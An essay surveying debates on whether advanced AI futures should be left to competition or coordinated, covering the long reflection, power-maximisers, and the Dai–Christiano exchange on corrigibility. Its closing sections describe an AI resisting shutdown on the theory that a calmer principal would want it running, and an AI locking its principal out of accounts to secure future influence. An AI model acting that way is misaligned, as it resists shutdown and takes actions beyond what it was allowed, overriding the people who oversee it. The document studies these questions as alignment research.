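A hypothetical example shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose 20 blocs must all agree to end the reflection, and each is independently 90% likely to agree in any given decade. The chance that all 20 agree in a given decade is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the average wait is about 80 years. With 50 blocs, the chance is about half a percent per decade and the average wait is more than 1,900 years. If people grow fonder of the static world as they get used to it, the 90% falls and the wait gets longer.

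Hanson's second point also undermines the purpose of a long reflection, which is meant to keep competition from deciding what people value. If living without change teaches people to dislike change, their circumstances have still shaped their conclusions, much as ten years of competing taught Gail and Walter to love growth. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, prompted by MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, similarly argues that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

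Some commenters accepted that a long reflection would be fairly dystopian but defended it as better than the alternatives. One compared it with AI destroying humanity and with what editing and economic pressure would do to people who had copied their brains into computers. Hanson described a society of such copies, or "ems", in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. A commenter suggested that he dislikes the long reflection simply because he doesn't mind a future without much of what people value now. Hanson answered that the age of em contains a lot that he values, probably more than the present world does. He prefers an unconstrained age of em to a reflection that lasts forever, and has little confidence that the constraints people would choose after a long reflection would improve things.

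The commenters also disagreed about whether humans could tolerate a static world. One pointed out that most of human history was static compared with the past two centuries, and others mentioned conservative politics, opposition to new building, and Stone Age technologies that barely changed for tens of thousands of years. If people can tolerate a static world, a long reflection looks more feasible, but it also becomes more likely that they would never end it.

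The most useful reply was that Hanson had misread what the reflection would forbid. People could still make many changes that would be hard to reverse, as long as they kept some core of truth-seeking and ruled out changes that are impossible to reverse. A counter-reply in the thread was that reversibility is always a question of how difficult the reversal would be, and that perhaps only total extinction is strictly irreversible. If so, someone still has to decide how difficult a reversal must be before the rules forbid the change, and the lower that threshold is, the more intrusive the rules become.

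Hanson and the commenter are talking about different pauses, as Dai and Christiano were in 2019. Hanson argues against a civilisation that stops nearly all change, while the commenter defends one that keeps growing and inventing but postpones a few final commitments. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, so they may disagree less than the title of his post suggests.

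Another commenter suggested that delay is more likely to work when people have little to gain from going ahead. People will not forgo a technology that benefits them personally and soon, such as a treatment that stops ageing, while philosophers debate whether an ageless society is desirable. They might hold back from something very expensive with no clear benefit to themselves. Settling distant galaxies is like this for most people, since the returns would arrive long after they had died, but not for anyone who wants expansion for its own sake.

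### Keeping power-maximisers from arising or winning

Such people are Carlsmith's power-maximisers, who do not want to join an agreement to stop a race. In the payoff table where Gail is one of them, racing is always worth 3 more to her than pausing, so the penalty needed to stop her must exceed 3, compared with 1 for the ordinary Gail. The fishers of Alanya could run their scheme because all of them wanted fish the next year. The power-maximising Gail would have to be coerced, which suggests the need for a world government, or at least a coalition strong enough to act like one.

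Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent such values from arising or from gaining enough power to be a problem. This could mean banning the creation of agents with power-maximising values, or enforcing limits on space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, technological progress or the build-up of weapons. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of this remedy, but he wants people to see how frightening it is before they adopt it.

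One of Carlsmith's doubts is whether an authority could limit competition in this way. It would need great foresight, including about its own internal conflicts. Selection happens at many levels, among firms, states, ideas and AI systems, and nobody knows whether an authority would have to control all of them. An audience member pointed out that the first power-maximisers would probably pursue power only partially, and Carlsmith agreed that the same pressure operates by degrees. It is fairly easy to state a rule against building a certain kind of AI, but much harder to police the gradual process by which ordinary owners and officials come to enjoy power for its own sake.

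He also doubts that people would get the kind of control they had in mind. Those who argue for more control usually imagine it working well, but the fair comparison is between a competitive world and the control they would actually get. That control might be totalitarian or incompetent, keep newcomers out as a guild or monopoly does, or end learning and experiment altogether.

Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a global tyranny could last much longer than past tyrannies. There would be no outside world to show that life could be better, and the rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid changes that threaten the regime". Assadi therefore suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government.

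An undecided principal faces a further difficulty. An authority that suppresses certain values has already decided that they are bad, so the principal's reflection would begin with some answers excluded. Walter may not mind losing the option of burning galaxies for speed. But if the ban grew to include every value that might give its holder an edge, it would start to exclude views he might have reached by honest thought. An audience member proposed banning only power-maximisers and letting all other values flourish. Carlsmith thought a short list would make the problem easier, provided someone had first checked the other ways decent values might lose.

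Another member of the audience said that targeted constraints on competition closely resemble what liberal democracies have done with capitalism. Carlsmith more or less agreed, adding that the true answer is sometimes boring. That precedent is encouraging up to a point, but a worldwide authority would lack the neighbours that liberal democracies have always competed with and been compared with.

A civilisation that limited its competitiveness could also lose to aliens that had not. Carlsmith accepts this, but guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

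### Could defence do the job instead?

If resources were easy enough to defend, most of this control would be unnecessary, because power-maximisers could not take what other people had. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this case in comments on Carlsmith's talk. He thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that conflict in space favours defence in most respects, and so estimated that doing nothing about power-maximisers would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation. This assumes that almost nothing is lost if defence has the advantage and almost everything is lost if it does not. He still wanted serious safeguards in case defence does not have the advantage, and for as long as people remain unsure whether it does.

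The reasoning is that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever gets to a star system first can defend it using a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more. One counterargument is that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge, so safety would mean building less efficient ones. Another is that an attacker might be able to set off a destructive chain reaction, such as making a star explode. The 80% is one person's judgement about engineering that nobody has attempted, and Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours defence.

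Even if the 80% is right, a defensive advantage protects only what a principal already holds. Suppose Gail and Walter can launch equally fast probes from the same place, and Walter waits ten years. Gail's probes reach every galaxy ten years before his. If the first to arrive can hold a galaxy with few resources, she keeps them all. A ten-year delay would reduce civilisation's total by only about one part in a hundred million, but Walter would lose nearly everything that was still unclaimed. Greenblatt himself lists a race to launch probes among the ways people who want to reflect could be at a disadvantage.

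Gail and Walter could solve this problem by agreeing in advance who gets which galaxies. Strong defences would help them keep the agreement, because each could hold an allotted share without trusting the other. But they would still need to agree before the first launch and stop anyone who launched early, so they would depend, at least for a while, on the coordination that defence was supposed to replace.

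A commenter on the talk noted that if some distant settlement became a place of great suffering, nobody could fight a just war to end it. The defensive advantage that lets Walter think in peace would also protect a tyrant, so anyone worried about what happens in other people's territory would want some common law in place before the settlers left.

Vacuum decay is a worse problem. This is a hypothetical event in which space falls into a more stable state, and the change spreads outwards and destroys everything it reaches. Greenblatt thought it about 40% likely that an agent in our universe could trigger something like this, going by what better-informed people had told him. He didn't count it as a failure of defence, because nobody gains resources from it. But if it is possible, someone with very few resources could destroy everything, and no one could prevent it by guarding only their own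 territory. As Greenblatt noted, that would require policing everywhere.

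## The view that competition produces or protects good values

A world government, a treaty or a ban on certain values would restrict competition, and that would be a mistake if competition is a source of good values. Some people argue that competition created the values humans prize and might create similar ones among AIs. Others argue that it corrects people who think badly. These claims are independent. For example, someone might believe that rivalry between tribes made humans capable of kindness, but that rivalry today does nothing to correct a billionaire who thinks badly.

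### Kindness as a way to win

In a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, published the following month, Millidge argued that competition created human values. He starts from Scott Alexander's fear that AIs, which can copy themselves very quickly, will end up in Malthusian competition, where their numbers grow until each has barely enough to survive. Any value that doesn't help its holder survive or multiply would then disappear, leaving a world of identical power-maximisers.

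Millidge checks this against nature, where many organisms already live under Malthusian conditions. The ocean contains an enormous variety of plankton, though it is much the same everywhere and one might expect a single best type to have displaced the others. One reason he gives is that an organism has limited energy, and what it uses for one ability is unavailable for another, so different organisms specialise. New species also create openings for others. And when one type becomes very common, the rest evolve to counter it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

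The hawk–dove game, a standard model in biology, shows how frequency-dependent selection works. Animals meet in pairs over food worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each ends up with −2 on average because of injuries. If a fraction x of the animals are hawks, a hawk's expected payoff is 2(1 − x) − 2x, or 2 − 4x, and a dove's is 1 − x. Hawks do better than doves when x is below one-third and worse when it is above, so the population settles at one-third hawks. Neither type dies out, which supports Millidge's point about variety, but it also means that selection doesn't eliminate the hawks.

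Millidge thinks human values came from the same process. A group whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured whatever held groups together. Affection helps an animal keep allies, curiosity makes it explore, and anger makes it punish cheats. Even envy is useful in his account, because it makes animals resist large gaps in power, which would let one member of a group ignore the rest. Many mammals have something like these drives. Human societies built ideas such as duty, charity and justice on them and taught these ideas to their children. Millidge counts liberalism as a later invention of this kind, since it lets people who disagree about ultimate questions work together. He notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries, and he thinks societies of AIs might invent similar things.

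Millidge sees little value in slack, the surplus wealth that Assadi says lets people keep uncompetitive practices. He thinks people with slack mostly drift, because there are far more ways to spoil a working arrangement than to improve it, and that they often end up with things even they do not value.

Commenters on Millidge's transcript doubted that competition would lead back to anything very human. One argued that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs are good for walking, and evolution would not have favored either.

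It is also unclear whether coming from competition counts in a value's favour. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in ways that make them untrustworthy. If people care more about relatives than strangers only because ancestors who did so left more descendants, the strength of that feeling is poor evidence that strangers matter less. Walter might drop such a value after thinking about where it came from. So even if competition gave him all his present values, that alone gives him no reason to welcome the next ones it produces.

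### Six conditions for cooperation

Millidge does not expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere. He names six conditions for them and considers how AI might change each.

| Condition | Why it matters | What AI might do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Many agents can combine against one | One AI may come to outmatch all the others |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides have a reason to deal | AIs with one fixed goal each may have little to trade |
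| Cheating is possible | Honesty and trust have a purpose | AIs may read each other's minds, which would end cheating |
| Memory and reputation | Bad conduct has later costs | AIs may remember everything, which would help |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate | AIs may share their internal states directly, which would help |
| Limited computing power | Simple moral rules save effort | AIs may calculate afresh each time whether cheating pays |

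Some of these changes would produce more cooperation but fewer of the values people associate with it. If no AI could cheat, AIs would have no use for trust. If an AI could always work out whether stealing would benefit it, it would have no use for a rule against stealing, even if it never stole. AIs might also merge instead of trading. Millidge expects a merged mind's values to reflect those of its members, because a mind that cared only about paperclips would have trouble recruiting anyone who didn't. A commenter replied that it could recruit an AI that wanted staples and had 1% of the bargaining power by forming a merged mind that cared 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples.

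The most important condition for competition to produce good values among humans is that they have roughly equal power. Another commenter objected that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, and that humanity's treatment of other animals is a better guide to how a much stronger party behaves.

The payoffs from Gail and Walter's original table show why equality matters. In the repeated game, she had reason to cooperate because Walter would otherwise race in every later round, leaving her with 1 each time. Now suppose she is so strong that his punishment leaves her with r instead of 1. If d is again the probability of another round, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − d) to her and racing is worth 4 + rd/(1 − d), so she should cooperate only if

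d ≥ 1/(4 − r).

Walter can make cheating a mistake only if another round is at least 50% likely when r is 2, or at least 67% likely when r is 2.5. Once r reaches 3, he can't, however long they go on dealing with each other.

Millidge replies that being stronger than any other single party is very different from being stronger than all of them together, because weaker parties can form a coalition. He expects most of the interesting politics to happen between those two points. He hopes that if people build many AIs whose values overlap with human ones, those AIs will band together against the occasional paperclip-maximiser. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on the values people give the AIs at the start, so it is not an argument that competition alone will produce good values. He also suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people can take part in AI society instead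 of watching it. A commenter was surprised by this, because he expected humans in such a world to be dead before the interesting cooperation began.

### Caring about friends and finding them useful

The longest objection in the comments concerns two reasons an agent might be friendly. It might care about its friends for their own sake, as humans often do because of evolution, or it might have worked out that having friends helps it get something else.

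The commenter argues that friendliness adopted only for its benefits is fragile, even when it has become a habit. He had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years when someone suggested a better one, and after a little thought he switched. An agent that cooperates only for the benefits will drop its allies just as easily when the benefits end. This does not require superintelligence, since ordinary people revise thousands of habits in this way. A capable AI could therefore get all the benefits of cooperation, curiosity and play without caring about any of them.

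Competition rewards cooperative behaviour, which evolution happened to secure in humans through real affection. In AIs, competition might secure the same behaviour through calculation, and that possibility weakens the analogy with human history. Another commenter compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations, keep agreements and form alliances. These traits are very useful to people, but he did not care about any corporation for its own sake, and thought a world containing only corporations would be dead.

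Millidge mostly agreed. He said he was claiming only that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, not that it always or systematically does. He still thinks many kinds of competition may lead to cooperation, but accepts that this cooperation might exclude humans and might not resemble the values people now think of as good. This claim is much too weak to justify leaving the future to competition, though it does count against the view that competition can only destroy.

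### What a power-maximising world might keep

If Millidge's conditions fail and power-maximisers win, their world might still contain some of what people value. Carlsmith fears this outcome, but he raised that possibility in his July 2025 talk because he thought people might be underrating such a world.

Power-maximisers would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another, so they would keep learning and would probably become as intelligent as they could. Whether they would be conscious is an open question. Their world would contain a great deal of consciousness if any agent that can model itself and reflect on its own thinking is conscious, but it might contain none if consciousness depends on some detail of human brains that a more efficient mind can do without.

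Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure, beauty and cooperation. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but he finds that harder to believe than the case for consciousness. Some people hope beauty will survive because well-designed things tend to be beautiful, but he answers that missiles aren't very beautiful and factories are only all right. Cooperation may survive because it is useful, but he notes that people are often not nice to the weak, from whom they have little to gain.

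A world of competing power-maximisers might at least be varied. A universe of paperclips seems bleak partly because it is the same everywhere, whereas they might form something like an ecosystem, with strategies that keep changing. Carlsmith suggests that how people feel about nature now may be a fair guide to how they would feel about such a world. But nature contains a great deal of suffering as well as variety, and power-maximisers would still fight wars.

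An audience member wondered whether such a world might contain valuable things that nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith thought this possible but was wary of counting on it, because any specific thing is unlikely to appear by accident. Another audience member asked why he did not treat markets as the model of competition, since firms succeed by giving people what they want. He replied that markets respond to the wants of those who can pay, and that two unconscious AIs, one making staples and the other paperclips, could trade profitably with each other while nothing of value happened.

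Carlsmith does not claim to know how far strong selection for power would separate power from goodness. But he thinks unrestrained competition would plausibly be really bad, and that this is plausible enough that nobody should simply let it run. Uncertainty about consciousness alone seems enough to justify that caution.

### Whether competition keeps people's thinking honest

The claim that competition corrects bad thinking does not depend on where values came from. It matters most for decoupling, because if Walter's AI keeps his fortune safe however he spends his time, nothing forces him to think well. Christiano, who proposed decoupling, says this worries him and gives three examples. He reuses the names Alice and Bob for different people, not the earlier rivals who both want time to think.

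Alice doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think seriously about the question. Bob's community reasons so badly that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its wealth. Charlie is careless, and over a long enough period he will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. Normally Alice would lose out to people who care more about future influence, Bob's community to people with more accurate beliefs, and Charlie to more careful people. Under perfect decoupling, all three would keep their shares and might spend them on projects nobody really likes.

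Competition corrects Charlie best, because his mistakes lose him resources. It corrects only some of the mistakes Bob's community makes. If the community misunderstands medicine or engineering, its rivals will overtake it, but if it misjudges what a galaxy is for, it can still gather galaxies as fast as anyone. In Alice's case, competition replaces someone who doesn't care about influence with someone who does, but who may also not have thought about what the influence is for.

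In the comments, Wei Dai went further, suggesting that human deliberation may have got as far as it has only because of competition, and that very few people know how to deliberate well without it. He says today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in living standards. He thinks that without such pressure a society's standards can decay or drift at random, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

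If Dai is right about the history, competition spread good reasoning because good reasoning was useful for war and production. This gives some reason to expect competition to protect science, but much less reason to expect it to protect moral thought, since competition also spread farming among people who may have been better off as foragers.

Dai also pointed out that people reason partly to show off. By arguing well or holding the right opinions, they display intelligence and loyalty, which bring them status, jobs, friends and partners. If AIs took over the competition for resources, this motive might disappear or change. Walter, for example, might find that he had thought hard mainly because it helped his career. Dai could not picture what deliberation would look like after such a change.

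### Two estimates of what bad deliberation costs

Dai asked Christiano what fraction of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly. He had in mind people who never escape a bad idea, or who fall for one and then tell their AIs to lock it in. Dai's own answer was easily more than 50%.

Christiano guessed that "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, would lose about 10% of the future's value, and that "hard" ones would lose a further 10%. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his numbers, competition would preserve about 5% of the future's value. Greenblatt guessed that doing nothing about power-maximisers would lose about 20%. If both guesses were right, unrestricted competition would lose about four times as much value as it preserved. If Dai's figure were right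 and competition could prevent half of the loss, it would preserve more than 25%, which is more than Greenblatt's 20%. Dai did not say how much of the loss competition could prevent, and all these figures are personal guesses.

Dai's estimate rests mainly on what he saw around him. In local policy discussions, he said, personal attacks had become normal, and people weighed arguments according to the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him had become certain that the American presidential election had been stolen, and he could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had once trusted with much of his money, now feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine. Dai accepted that this was not direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to find without seeing the far future. He thought the decline might continue because people hold beliefs partly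 as signals, so beliefs may change as aimlessly as fashions in clothing, and because new technology such as cable news and social media unintentionally disrupts habits of reasoning.

Christiano's estimate is lower because he saw little evidence of widespread and permanent backsliding. Many of the bad cases he could think of depended on insecure property or the threat of violence, both of which successful decoupling would remove. He attributed most of the easy losses to people locking in a poor view before they could abandon it. Dai replied that Christiano seemed to assume that almost everyone eventually abandons bad ideas, and asked what mechanism would make them do so.

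Their disagreement is partly about time. The decline Dai described happened over years or decades, and a society might recover from it in a century. A slow recovery does little harm if nobody can lock anything in, as the earlier figures on delay suggest, but even a temporary decline could do lasting damage if AI lets people fix their opinions permanently within a decade.

### Cultures that no longer die out

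Hanson has a more general theory of what goes wrong when competition weakens, which he calls cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that a culture works well only while cultures are varied enough, and selection between them is strong enough, to keep up with the rate of change. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. When one of them adopted customs that did not work, war, famine or disease soon destroyed it, and its neighbours took its place. Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, elites everywhere share much the same culture, and cultures rarely die.

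Hanson thinks technology and business practices are still improving very quickly, because a firm can try a new production method by itself. He sees the problem in norms and marks of status, which a person cannot easily change alone because everyone else enforces them. In his view, these can improve only if whole cultures compete. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which outlines a talk he gave in 2024, traces this view to the biological claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them.

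His main evidence is falling fertility. If it continues, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups that keep apart from the wider culture and double every twenty years, such as the Amish, would then take over within a few centuries. At that rate, two million people would become about eight billion in 240 years. Assadi doubts this kind of projection.

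Falling fertility may result from strong selection for the wrong customs rather than from weak selection. Customs once passed mostly from parents to children, so a custom that left people childless tended to disappear. Now they pass mostly between strangers, and a custom can spread by taking up time and money that people would have spent on a family. If so, more competition of the same kind would not help.

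Hanson argues that people should care whether their culture is "adaptive", meaning good at surviving and spreading, because a line of descendants that dies out cannot achieve anything else its founders wanted. This is a good reason for Walter to make sure that whatever he cares about survives, but it doesn't show that the most adaptive values are the best ones. A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several different things, including a culture's success at winning converts or producing children and an AI's success at earning money for its owner. The reader noted that modern capitalism does well at making money while birth rates fall.

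In that post, Hanson suggests that AI could end cultural drift if people let capitalism run the world of AIs more freely than they let it run their own. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that people could make digital minds faster than the economy could grow, so without regulation the minds' wages would soon fall to subsistence level. Poverty, disease and war could then kill digital minds as easily as they killed people several centuries ago, and selection would be strong again.

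Intent alignment would get in the way, because AIs kept tied to human culture cannot evolve cultures of their own. Hanson considers this a neglected downside of AI safety. He thinks Walter's obedient AI would carry all the faults of Walter's culture into the future. Another reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Another problem is that, if digital minds can suffer, the cure would subject them to conditions that most people are glad to have escaped.

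### Competition within limits

Gail might use these arguments to defend racing without reflecting, but Millidge's account requires many agents of roughly equal power who keep dealing with one another, and she would end that condition by winning the race. Dai's and Hanson's arguments also need a variety of competitors. Because Gail cares a great deal about influence, she would pass the test that Alice fails, even if she never asked what the influence was for.

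These arguments are stronger as a reason to keep some competition. Christiano still favours decoupling overall, but hopes people can keep part of the discipline that competition provides. He would rather states compete to be good places to live than fight wars. Principals can also discipline themselves. Christiano suggests that a careful deliberator would look for choices that would make him lose in open competition, then think hard about whether he still endorses them. For example, if Walter's community rejected a medicine that every rival used, he could treat the difference as a warning and check his reasons without first losing his fortune.

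Christiano doubts that most people are careful enough to do this unprompted, so he is open to temporary restrictions on what people can do with their resources, to be relaxed once they show a fairly high level of competence. Dai thought that almost nobody was studying how to write and enforce agreements about honest persuasion, including how to define manipulation, and wanted many more people to do so. Christiano agreed that the subject was neglected, and considered the value lost to bad deliberation comparable in importance to AI alignment.

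Even Hanson does not want to bring back famine and war. He now thinks the most promising approach is to steer culture deliberately, which would require learning how to manage it, building more competent governments, and persuading people to value adaptation more. He considers the last step the hardest. Walter would question that step because it settles in advance part of what Walter is trying to decide.

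Christiano is most interested in limiting certain kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible, because he thinks premature lock-in causes most of the avoidable loss. Such a limit would stop Bob's community from instructing its AIs to follow its present doctrine forever. But rivals who want time to think may need binding commitments too, such as an early promise that whoever wins will share. A rule that protected deliberation would have to allow such promises while forbidding commitments like Bob's, and the people writing it would have to agree on the difference before AI made either kind easy.

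## Whether a corrigible AI can compete for a principal who has not decided

While Walter is still undecided, he needs his AI to gather resources as well as Gail's does. He loses little by taking time to think if it can, but otherwise he loses ground however faithfully it obeys him. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano argued about this in September 2019, in the comments on Christiano's essay about the strategy-stealing assumption. Much of their discussion was about what instruction a principal like Walter would be giving.

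### An AI that respects its principal's mistakes

Dai's objection, outlined earlier, was that an AI that respects its principal's present wishes also respects the mistaken ones. He thought this would be especially harmful when rival AIs could exploit those mistakes. Suppose Walter is convinced that batteries have no future and won't let his AI invest in them. Gail's AI can then buy the battery plants he already owns at a price he thinks is generous.

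The mistake most directly relevant to strategy stealing is failing to understand a rival's plan. Suppose Gail's AI spends five years buying small ports, lending money to shipping firms and paying for a common standard for cargo software. No single step looks important, but together they give her control of a region's trade. Walter's AI comes up with the same plan and explains it to him, but he sees only a proposal to buy some run-down ports and turns it down.

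Dai thought that until someone described in detail what the human and the AI do when they "steal" a strategy, it was unjustified to assume by default that they would succeed.

A principal with a settled goal could make the same mistakes, but he can remedy them by telling his AI what he ultimately wants and asking it to ignore his opinions about how to get there. Walter can't do this because he can't yet say what he ultimately wants.

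### What Christiano meant by short-term preferences

Christiano replied that he meant an instruction to acquire flexible influence, not an order like "start a car company". An AI with that instruction would not have to share Walter's opinion of batteries.

Dai objected that Christiano's earlier posts had described something much narrower. He had three designs in mind: an AI that takes whatever action its user would most approve of, one that does what its user would tell it to do, and one that learns the user's immediate aims. The last might correct errors that the user would recognise as errors, but it would not pursue very different short-term aims to serve the user's long-term values better. Dai thought Christiano was using "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that such an AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete, probably without intending to.

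Christiano said that Dai had confused methods for one stage of training with descriptions of the finished AI. Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person works with AI assistants to reach better decisions than he could alone. In distillation, a new AI learns to do what that combined system does, and can then serve as an assistant in the next round. Dai's three designs were candidates for the distillation step. The AI that people would eventually use would have learned from a system much more capable than Walter, and its view of which resources are worth having would include everything that rival AIs know on the subject.

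Christiano conceded to Dai that an AI trained only to learn its user's immediate aims would probably not be competitive enough for the strategy-stealing argument to apply. He also admitted that one of his older posts had confused the terms "narrow" and "short-term". So they agreed that an AI limited to what Walter can think of would lose to Gail's, but they still disagreed about whether an AI could go beyond those limits and remain corrigible.

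Christiano answered that corrigibility concerns preferences on reflection, roughly what a person would want after thinking about it properly. He argued that nothing else would make sense. In a complicated situation Walter can't tell whether he is in control or well informed, so his wish to be in control can't just be a wish to feel in control.

A commenter on *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, Dai's later summary of what these discussions had settled, illustrated the idea with the game-playing program AlphaZero. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests at once, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a very long search. According to another comment, for a reasonable program, the preference on reflection amounts to the true chance of winning after each possible move. The choice is therefore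 short-term only in that it concerns the next move, since judging that move well requires considering the rest of the game.

### Six meanings of "short" and "long"

Issa Rice, another reader, was still confused and listed six ways a preference might be short or long. Christiano then explained which he had meant.

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | What happens soon | What happens far in the future | Short |
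| What the AI works towards | The value of its next action | An open-ended goal | Short |
| How much the person has reflected | What he wants now | What he would want after much thought | Long |
| How far the AI searches | A limited search | A search that finds surprising consequences | Only a matter of how good the AI is |
| How the AI aims at his wishes | "Whatever he wants", as such | The particular thing he in fact wants | A separate question |
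| What the person can check | Reasons he can follow unaided | Reasons he can assess with AI help | Not part of what he meant |

The "time" row misled at least one reader, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. He objected that an AI serving short-term preferences on reflection ought to feed people sweets, because people like the taste and avoid sweets only for longer-term reasons. Christiano explained that he meant a person's preferences about the near future, which depend partly on later consequences. Walter's wish to own a port next year is short-term in this sense, even if he wants the port for what it might let him do in fifty years.

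The last row bears on whether Walter can copy Gail's plan for the ports. If his AI may do only what he can understand unaided, it can't carry out a plan that is beyond him. Dai pointed this out and suggested splitting the row in two, one for a person who could come to understand a plan with help and one for a person who could only take part in a procedure that scores it. In the second case, Walter could ask several AI assistants to check the port prices, the traffic forecasts and the terms of the loans, then approve the plan because it scored well, without understanding how it works. Dai guessed that Christiano had this in mind when he thought about competition. Such a procedure would answer the objection about copying if the assistants are reliable and Walter is willing to act on a score that contradicts his own impression. People can measure how much time such checks add.

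An undecided principal has most at stake on the question of reflection. Rice observed that a person's present self and his reflective self would disagree about many things, since that is the point of reflecting, so an AI that follows the reflective self will probably make the present one unhappy. Christiano answered that he cared about a person's "actual preferences" and would rather have an AI that satisfied those than any other kind. He thought some idealised process of reflection was the best way anyone could hope to find them, but accepted that any particular process might fail. For example, the reflective self might turn out to be selfish, with values opposed to those of the person who began reflecting.

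Walter is still deliberating, and his AI is supposed to anticipate what he will conclude. If it could do that reliably, he could ask it for his conclusions and stop deliberating. Otherwise, it has to rely on things that would be true whatever he concluded, such as that he will be glad to have more money and to have stayed in charge of it.

Christiano wanted the AI to stop there and not guess at the rest. In the 2019 comments he said that estimating a person's values and then optimising for the estimate seemed much worse than doing what the person wanted, which might mean getting into a good position and asking him later. His 2017 essay on corrigibility explains the danger. If an AI cooperates with Walter only because it believes they share the same long-term values, a slight error in its copy of those values makes them adversaries, since it will want to protect its version from his corrections.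 A corrigible AI with the same error knows that Walter would want the copy to improve, so it helps him improve it.

Dai still doubted that an AI gathering influence on these terms would keep up. In another branch of the discussion he asked what would happen if the user failed to see that something was valuable, such as a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano answered that if the user expected other agents' resources to prove more useful than his own, the AI would clearly do better by the user's own judgment if it did what the others were doing. Dai replied that a person playing chess against a superhuman program may know that it is getting the better positions, but this doesn't help him unless he hands every decision to a program of his own that plays directly to win and ignores his ideas about how to win. Christiano had already said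 that he was short of time, and the exchange ended there.

The chess example works well against pausing for approval, since a player who vets each move will lose. It works less clearly against pausing use, because Walter could tell his AI to pursue influence as single-mindedly as a chess program pursues checkmate, without consulting him about the moves. But nothing defines influence as exactly as the rules of chess define checkmate. What counts as having more influence depends partly on what one might want to do with it, so Walter's AI sometimes has to judge what he would want, which a chess program never has to do for its owner.

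### If Walter reaches for the off switch

Dai also worried that an AI guided by its principal's preferences on reflection might resist being shut down. Suppose Walter is frightened by something in the news and decides to shut his AI down, but the AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that he would let it keep running if he were calmer. If it acts on what a calmer Walter would want, it will resist the shutdown. It is then not corrigible in the narrow sense, which requires an AI to let its programmers switch it off.

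Christiano replied that phrases like "remain in control" and "shut down" must also mean what the person would mean by them on reflection. If a well-calibrated AI that understood this kind of argument decided not to obey, he would expect it to be right on average. He had argued in 2017 that an AI doesn't need a very accurate picture of people to predict that they want a machine to stop when they press its off switch, and that this prediction should get easier as AI improves. But he also told Dai that people might want to make an AI obey the switch in every case, for robustness, even if on reflection they would prefer something else.

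Dai thought this left a gap, which he recorded in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*. An AI might correctly learn that Walter wants to be able to correct it, but extrapolate badly and conclude that a wiser Walter would not want this. In the original exchange he also mentioned that the extrapolation could fail because the AI started from a mistaken picture of Walter's state of mind or modeled the wrong person. Christiano agreed that the AI would still need to be trying to do the right thing, and thought this was where people would mainly fail.

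Enforcing the switch would put Walter at only a small disadvantage against Gail. His AI could tell him that he was making a mistake and then stop. While it was off, he would be pausing acquisition, which would give Gail some reason to frighten him into pressing the button, but he could turn it on again the next morning. The disadvantage grows if the AI must obey his every "no" just as absolutely, including the one about the ports, because Dai's original objection then applies in full.

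Researchers have since tried to build obedience to the off switch into an AI's goals. This is difficult partly because an AI that cares only about how the future turns out has a reason to stay on. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* therefore compares fitting corrigibility to preferences about future states with putting a square peg in a round hole. "See that Walter has a great deal of influence in ten years' time" is such a preference, and an AI that took it literally might lock him out of his own accounts until the ten years were up.

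Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. In the conference version, Hudson notes that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and claims the method can make nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent an update without penalty, and the method uses those predictions to remove the advantage of actually preventing one. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks an AI's aims so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh a higher-ranked aim. Deference to humans, keeping its off switch accessible, truthfulness, and having little impact on the world all rank above the task.

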